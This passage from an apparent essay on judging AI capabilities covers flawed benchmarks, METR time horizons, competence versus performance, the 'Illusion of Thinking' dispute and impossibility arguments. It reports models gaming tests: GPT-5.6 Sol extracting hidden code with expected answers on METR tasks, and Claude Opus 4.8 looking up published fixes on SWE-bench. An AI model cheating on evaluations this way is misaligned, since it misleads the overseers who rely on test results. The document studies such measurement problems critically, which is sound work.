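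Real shortcuts can be harder to see. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which programs that detected pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays worked less well on another's, because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced the images. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from another, and that a program can recognise only which hospital an X-ray came from. If testers pool the images, the program will rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. If they test it on each hospital separately, it will score 50%, no better than guessing.

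### The sepsis model

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a program that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 76% to 83%, the measure used in the X-ray example.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and the program scored 63%. It flagged 6,971 patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis, and missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

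In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how Epic identified and dated cases of sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program also used antibiotics as one of its inputs for predicting sepsis. Its score could therefore go up because a doctor already suspected sepsis, when a warning was of little use. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out warnings that came after a clinician had intervened.

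If the program relied on doctors' suspicions, its accuracy should fall when testers use only data from before the doctors suspected anything. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that accuracy fell from 87% without this restriction to 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

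The Michigan figure was not true of every hospital either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old program and its successor on 227,091 stays in four health systems. The old one scored between 65% and 84%, so at its best site it did as well as Epic had claimed. Epic released the new one in 2022, and each site adjusted it to its own patients. It scored between 82% and 92%, and its scores fell by no more than three points when the researchers counted only predictions from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

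### Faulty questions

Sometimes the system does what the testers asked and the scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed. It passes if its own fix satisfies automated tests it cannot see. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

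OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered one bug, while the tests covered three.

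These faults make scores too low. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which models often failed, but it still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A programmer who solved every sound task but could not guess what the faulty ones required would score at most about 84%.

Leakage, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software, so it had evidently learned about the change in training. OpenAI then used another model to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification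 number. A model that remembers the repair can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. The score of 80.9% does not show how much each problem contributed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have passed them because some tests accept incomplete repairs, or because it had access to the answer.

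The software company Cursor tested the second possibility. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that summarises the study, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published repair in 63% of the tasks it solved, either in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This is a large drop, but much smaller than it would have been if the model had failed every task where it had looked up the repair. It seems the model could solve most of those tasks without doing so.

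Errors in a test can also hide how good a system is. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that all scores then rose, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Apparently, some correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key.

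Digital Applied's most striking figure is for GPT-5.5, which rose from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest problems. The corrections probably don't explain the whole increase. A score of 35% is about 18 of the original 50 problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Even if the model had wrongly been denied credit for all 12 corrected problems and had received none for the 7 removed, its corrected score would be only 30 out of 43, or 70%. The two scores also come from different dates, so different settings or ordinary variation may have contributed.

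Epoch AI has since built a test from 68 unsolved problems, so there are no known solutions to leak. A computer checks each proof, so the test needs no answer key. But someone has to translate each problem into a form the computer can check, and Epoch warns that these translations may contain errors.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even with sound questions, the result can depend on what the testers count as success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

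In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

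| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts the test |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits an employer who wants to know how much work the model will complete as instructed. It may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for copying an answer. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

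More tasks would make each estimate more precise without showing which rule is right. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the same tasks would help more. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, and evaluators can vary the wording too.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores. This argument from past cases influenced METR's judgment more than the new measurement did, although the other test scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

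### What a critic owes

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey justifies some caution about any score that nobody has checked. But the possibility of a flawed test is not enough to dismiss a particular score. A critic should name the flaw, say whether it raises or lowers the score, and describe a result that would reveal the flaw. A later section calculates how the chance of a flawed test limits what a score can prove.

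Cursor's study meets this standard. If looking up repairs had raised the model's score, the score should have fallen when the model could no longer look them up, and it did. The objection was right, but it does not explain the remaining 73%, and a critic who wants to dismiss that too has to identify another flaw.

Critics often overlook whether a benchmark's flaws raised or lowered scores. Landgrebe and Smith cite audits of flawed benchmarks as a reason to distrust high scores, but such audits support them only if the flaws made the scores too high. The errors in FrontierMath seem to have lowered scores, so they are evidence that the models were better than people thought.

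A critic also has to accept a test result that counts against their objection. Someone who suspected that Epic's new program still relied on doctors' suspicions should have expected its score to drop a lot when the researchers excluded the later predictions. The score fell by three points at most, so that reliance explains very little of it. The program's false alarms are still a good reason to hesitate before using it.

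Critics outside a company often cannot run such a test because they lack the data or the program, but they can describe it precisely enough for someone with access to run it. Sometimes nobody can run the test, as when there are too few quarters to show whether a model has memorized them. The flaw then remains possible but unproven, and it is better to limit the claim to cases the flaw cannot affect, such as forecasts of events after the model's release.

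## What success and failure show about ability and understanding

Even when a test has sound questions, no leaked answers and no shortcuts, a pass shows more about what a system can do than a fail does. If a program proves a difficult theorem once, without being given the proof, then it can prove that theorem. If it fails, we know only that it did not prove the theorem with those instructions, those tools and that much time. Every failure has to be judged relative to the *elicitation*, which is what testers call the prompts, tools and settings they use to bring out what a system can do.

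This asymmetry reverses when the claim is that a system *always* does something, not just that it *can*. One misplaced urgent letter refutes the claim that the hospital's program sorts every urgent letter correctly, but no number of correctly sorted ones proves it.

### Lucky successes and unlucky failures

The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. A model that guesses at random among four options is right about a quarter of the time, but it would get ten in a row only about once in a million attempts. Success that comes from memory can also show little about ability, as with the rival program that had stored the hospital's test letters.

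How often a system must succeed before we say it "can" do a task is partly a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. Below a tiny threshold ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold δ, the model has a stable capability and its successes are more than lucky guesses. The definition allows any δ between 0 and 1, and the right value depends on the use. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 95% for k = 300. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run the model 300 times and keep the proof that passes, and a burglar can use the same method on digital locks. The method doesn't work for a hospital that uses the model to judge a letter, because nobody knows which of 300 different verdicts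 is right.

A single failure may have a trivial cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions a random error in the output, an ambiguous question, and software that misreads the model's answer. It recommends looking for a pattern across groups of similar tasks before diagnosing a missing capability. By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row put the success rate below about 1%, but only for the prompt the testers used. Failures are stronger evidence when skilled people with a strong reason to succeed have tried many different approaches. After enough such attempts, it is reasonable to conclude that the system cannot do the task, and that conclusion depends on an argument that they tried the right approaches.

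### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly has not forgotten how to add. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI. In one of his examples, some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the task. An image classifier confidently labels certain pictures as, say, an armadillo, while people see only noise or abstract patterns. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels, but people were free to say "that's just noise". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between the classifier's label and another one, they chose the classifier's label at a rate well above chance.

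Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. Researchers can give the machine the limits that biology places on people, for example by blurring the parts of a picture that the eye sees poorly. They can also place the machine's limits on people, or give people and machines different versions of the task, each suited to the one taking it.

*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two mistakes in judging language models by human standards. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the competence the test was designed to measure. For example, a model may answer badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet consistently assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, which most adults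 barely notice. A model may also fail because it has too little room to write out its working, or because some other internal process interferes. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that humans don't, although a program can still add numbers if its method is one no child has learnt.

The distinction between competence and performance is useful but easy to abuse, since someone defending a system's competence can explain any failure as a slip in performance. To test that excuse, the defender has to name the obstacle so that someone can remove it and see whether the results improve. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does roughly this for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe. Some models answer questions about other people's beliefs correctly but fail to use the answers when they act. There are three possible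 explanations: they might lack the capacity, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the beliefs without any connection to how they choose actions. Telling a model to think about the other player first improves its play, which favours the second explanation. According to the book, the decisive experiment would be to alter the model's internal representation of a belief during a game such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and check whether its moves change.

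### Would it succeed if it tried?

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin turn the idea into a definition in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed were it to try. This is a *conditional analysis*, which explains an ability by what would happen under a condition. It gives the right answer for a model trained to refuse requests for computer viruses. The model's measured accuracy at writing them may be zero, but it has the capability if it would write working viruses as soon as someone got round the refusal. "Trying" needs a technical meaning here, because the definition need not assume that a model has a will.

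Whether a model counts as having an ability depends largely on how far testers may go to make it try. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. Without some such line, the analysis would be too generous. It would imply that most people can speak Finnish because they could learn it with enough lessons. The paper also makes "reliably" more precise by requiring average performance to stay well above a baseline when testers slightly reword the questions and prompts.

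A model that runs out of space is a harder case. Suppose a company caps each answer at 64,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and someone asks for a list that takes 328,000. The model fails even if it can work out what belongs in the list. Whether it would succeed if it tried depends on what we hold fixed, since it would fail with the cap in place but might succeed without it. Philosophers similarly say that a swimmer in the desert has the general ability to swim but no opportunity. If the cap is only a setting on the company's servers, the model likewise lacks the opportunity. If the model cannot handle longer texts at all, its own ability is limited, but the failure still doesn't show that it misunderstands the task.

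An old objection to conditional analyses of ability also applies to AI. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed if he tried to take one, but he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. A model that represents what another player believes but never acts on it is similar. Someone worried about hidden dangers should count the capability as present, because a different prompt may lead the model to use it, but someone who wants to rely on it in daily use should not.

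### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure of *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off a public dispute over what failures show. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models had done worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better. This suggested that the older questions had leaked into training. The researchers therefore tested the models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

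In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks to the third peg, and afterwards move them back on top of the largest. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.

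Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained the full algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues took these results to suggest fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

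Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves soon becomes very long:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,200 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

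The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not have listed the moves for 13 disks or more. Lawsen also noticed that the researchers had marked models down for failing to get six or more pairs across in a boat for three, which is impossible under the rules. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

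The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The objection about length explains the failures with 13 disks but not those with eight, as the table shows. Lawsen at first assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again at each step, which would have meant they reached the length limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers pointed out that they don't, he conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. He then argued that the models chose to stop, and cited one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

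In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but kept the main finding. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that only cut its list short would make no illegal moves. Models also did badly on the river crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which can be solved in only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the short program is a textbook exercise that was probably in the models' training data. That is plausible, and it makes Lawsen's successes weak evidence of reasoning, though they do show that the models could state the method.

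### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. Once they used only solvable river crossings, the model solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. This takes little planning, because one pair can stay on the boat and take one new pair across each time, repeating the same two moves until everyone is over. The model still had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, which takes real planning.

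On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length could not be the problem. The model still failed at about eight disks, and they concluded that it had a cognitive limitation as well. But a model that gets 99% of single moves right would complete 255 in a row only 0.99²⁵⁵ of the time, or about 8%. A model can therefore be very good at each step and still fail the whole puzzle. Their other experiment is harder to explain this way. When two copies of the model took turns, the copies struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting anywhere, which looks more like poor planning than careless slips.

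*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate planning, deciding what to do, from execution, doing it. Models were given a list of words with a number for each, then a word at every turn, and asked for the running total, so they had nothing to plan. Models that answered without any working got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best of them fell below 50% within 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. This is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test makes the task a model can complete ten times longer. In practice the error rate also rose as models' earlier mistakes accumulated in their context, but this did not happen with reasoning models. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100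 steps in a single turn. The task is simpler than the Tower of Hanoi, so the figure does not apply to that puzzle, but much stronger models have since replaced all those that Apple tested.

A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. If c is the length of the task, r a noise rate and q the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, the accuracy is

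a = P(χ²_q < q/(rc²)),

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. For q = 2 this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 1/10,000, chosen for illustration, accuracy holds up at first and then drops much faster than it would if each step had the same independent chance of error:

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
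| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models and eight tasks, using 200,000 prompts. One task was a Tower of Hanoi with shuffled labels and a simple rule for every move, so the models had nothing to work out. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the decline. It also fitted most of the other tasks, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.

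This is good evidence that accumulating errors can produce such a collapse, but it does not account for everything Apple saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. The experiment with shuffled labels always used ten disks and varied only the number of moves, so it cannot explain why the first mistake would come earlier with more disks.

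If a model gets most single steps right, error correction should make it possible to complete a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system asks a model for one move at a time and keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p > 0.5, and all wrong votes agree, the correct move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the system errs about once in 96 million moves and finishes the puzzle about 99% of the time. Without voting, a model with 99% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were enough. However, the designers had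 divided the task into steps beforehand, so the system's success shows that the model can do the steps, which is a different ability from solving the puzzle alone.

The part of Apple's finding that held up is that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they had the instructions and enough space. It is much less clear that this was a failure of *reasoning*. Shojaee and colleagues count following a procedure exactly as part of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues count it as execution. More puzzles can show which kinds of mistake a given model makes, but they will not settle this disagreement over definitions.

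### Arguments that grant perfect performance

In defending their ban on tools, Shojaee and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book directs, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it. Since a computer does nothing except follow such rules, Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. He later set out the argument in steps:

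1. Programs are formal: they operate on symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

No score can count against this argument, because Searle grants a perfect one at the start. Nearly all the dispute is about step 3. According to the *systems reply*, the whole room understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. Searle answers that if the man memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would *be* the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. Critics think this answer relies on an intuition about the man. A rule book for fluent Chinese would be unimaginably large, and the man might need years for each answer, so our sense that nothing in the room understands may reflect how badly we picture it. The dispute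 seems to me a draw, because the story makes step 3 vivid but doesn't prove it.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The machine replies by looking up the next line. It would pass any test of that length, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are. Unlike Searle, he leaves open that a computer with the right inner workings could be intelligent, so inspecting those workings can provide relevant evidence.

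Block's argument requires only that his machine be possible in principle. In practice, it would have to store too many conversations. If a tester asks 20 questions and could choose each from 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that does well in long, unscripted questioning must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This rules out one rival explanation for its success, though it does not show that the system is intelligent. A fixed test of 1,000 letters does not rule out that explanation, because a system could pass by looking up stored answers.

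### Learning meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define *form* as marks and sounds, and *meaning* as the relation between these and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only form, so they argue that a system trained only on text has nothing from which to learn that relation.

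They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It gets by in small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and can't help.

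Saxon and colleagues call this an axiomatic argument, but the story about the bear also includes a prediction about performance, which has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. Their training text, unlike the islanders' messages, is full of advice about bears. A defender of the argument can point to this difference, but would then be conceding that text can contain enough information for a system to give useful answers about things it has never encountered.

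The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, but it rests on two premises that deserve more scrutiny. The first is that meaning consists in a relation to something outside language. Some philosophers hold that much of meaning lies in relations between words, such as "bachelor" implying "unmarried", and text contains many such relations. The second is that the systems in question learn only from form. Rapaport quotes Bender and Koller's definition of a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". Developers now also train many models on pictures, on people's ratings of answers, and on whether the programs they write run, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to those models.

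### Starting from what the systems do

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models understand, believe, want and intend. They start with ordinary descriptions of what the systems do. ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and summarises reports. From these descriptions they infer others. Something that answers a question correctly, and not by luck, normally knows the answer, and something that knows also believes. Something that acts on a request has an aim. They object to starting with the machinery ("it only predicts the next word") or with a theory of what minds require, and then deducing that language models have no minds. When critics say the systems lack something, such as a body or contact with the world, Cappelen and Dever reply that a mind may not need it or that the systems may have it.

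This reverses the usual burden of proof, and it is somewhat persuasive. Nobody studies a stranger's neurons before deciding that she knows the time of the next train. But saying that a chatbot "answers" questions may already assume what is in dispute. A recorded announcement also "tells" passengers when the train leaves, and nobody infers that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot, unlike a recording, handles follow-up questions, corrections and new problems. However, the man in Searle's Chinese room handles them too. Observing behaviour therefore does not settle the dispute, which is about whether we can safely infer that a machine "knows" something because it "answers" questions about it.

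Rapaport suggests that the meaning of "thinks" may broaden, as the meaning of "computer" did. In 1936, Turing used "computer" for a person who calculates, and by 1950 he was using it for machines as well. For Rapaport, what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, and accepting its output at face value has the same consequences however philosophers settle the question. Neither Searle nor Cappelen and Dever give the hospital a reason to expect more or fewer correctly sorted letters.

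### Does predictive success show that a model has got something right?

According to the *no-miracles argument* in philosophy of science, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s, our best theories are probably at least approximately true, because it would be a miracle if they predicted so well while being completely wrong about the world. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024), Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel ask whether the same reasoning applies to AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They conclude that if the original argument is sound, so is a version for AI, in which the best explanation of such success is that the system accurately represents important aspects of its target.

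The "if" matters because the original argument is controversial. Bas van Fraassen replied that successful theories need no such explanation, since scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. This reply seems even more apt for AI, where training adjusts a system until its predictions fit. But selection explains only why the surviving system fits the cases that people used to select it. Selection on old cases does not explain AlphaFold2's success in a contest on proteins whose structures the organisers had not yet published. Larry Laudan raised the more troublesome objection that past theories predicted well and turned out to be wrong about what exists, as with the ether thought to carry light.

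An AI system's success on new cases is a good reason to believe that it has picked up a real pattern, but a much poorer guide to which pattern, and it may not be the one researchers hoped for. The program that relied on the clerks' red stamp had correctly linked the stamp to urgent letters, and the pneumonia model had correctly found that asthmatics died less often under the care they received. AlphaFold2 may represent how amino acid sequences relate to finished shapes without representing how a protein folds. To find out which of two patterns a system has learned, researchers have to look for cases in which they would lead to different predictions.

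## Arguments that a system cannot do something

A failed test shows that a system did not do something under the conditions of that test. People who want to show that it never will usually argue from a theorem or from an account of how the system works. These *impossibility arguments* have a common form:

1. No system of type T can do task K. (This is the theorem, or the claim about the mechanism.)
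2. The real system is of type T, and the real job requires K. (This is the bridging premise.)
3. So the real system cannot do the job.

Critics seldom find a mistake in step 1, which is often a proof. When the argument fails, it is usually at step 2, because engineers build a system of another type or because the job turns out not to require K.

### Perceptrons

The mathematics in *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, is still correct. A single-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it must output "no" when both inputs are off, so 0 ≤ t. It must output "yes" when only one is on, so w₁ > t and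 w₂ > t. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so any weights that get these three cases right also produce a "yes" when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

Minsky and Papert proved deeper results about perceptrons that receive a picture through a layer of fixed detectors. For example, such a perceptron can compute whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector receives input from the whole picture.

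These limits do not apply to neural networks in general, though many readers came to think they did. A second layer of units solves the problem with two inputs. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third answers "yes" if the first unit is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending their study to many layers would be "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. Readers who gave the judgment the same authority as the theorems were mistaken. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation*, a way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers. Developers still use it to train language models. Historians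 disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, turned against the field's main goal in a 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, arguing that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible even in principle. He supported this with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader sees at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out.

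Bar-Hillel reasoned that choosing the right meaning of a word in one sentence takes knowledge of how big things are, and that other sentences take other knowledge. A translation program would therefore need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary. He dismissed the idea of supplying one as chimerical, because the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. He also assumed that a machine could have this knowledge only if somebody supplied it fact by fact, and that assumption turned out to be false when language models learned a great deal of it from ordinary text. Current models understand his example sentence, but this proves little, because textbooks have discussed it for decades and the models have surely read them. Their success with newly written sentences of the same kind is better evidence.

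His argument held, though, for every program of his day and for those of several decades afterwards, and he sensibly recommended that machines and human editors share the work. By writing "imaginable", he wrongly extended a conclusion about programs that people write by hand to programs that learn.

### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a well-known argument against language models in talks from 2023 onwards. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that no one could fix this without a major redesign.

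The same calculation applies to an *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The middle column below shows the chance of success if 1% of steps go wrong. The right-hand column shows the chance if the system also repairs 99% of those errors, so that only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error.

| Steps | No repairs | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
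| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, that no error can be undone and that every step matters. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens in an answer have to be right, the chance of success without repairs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With repairs, the chance of success still declines exponentially, but in this example the system can take 100 times as many steps before the chance falls to the same level. The voting system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks completed many more steps, because adding a few votes per step sharply reduces the error rate.

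### A half-life for AI agents

METR's time horizons offer a rough test of the assumptions. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life: an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If errors multiply in this way, either horizon can be calculated from the other.

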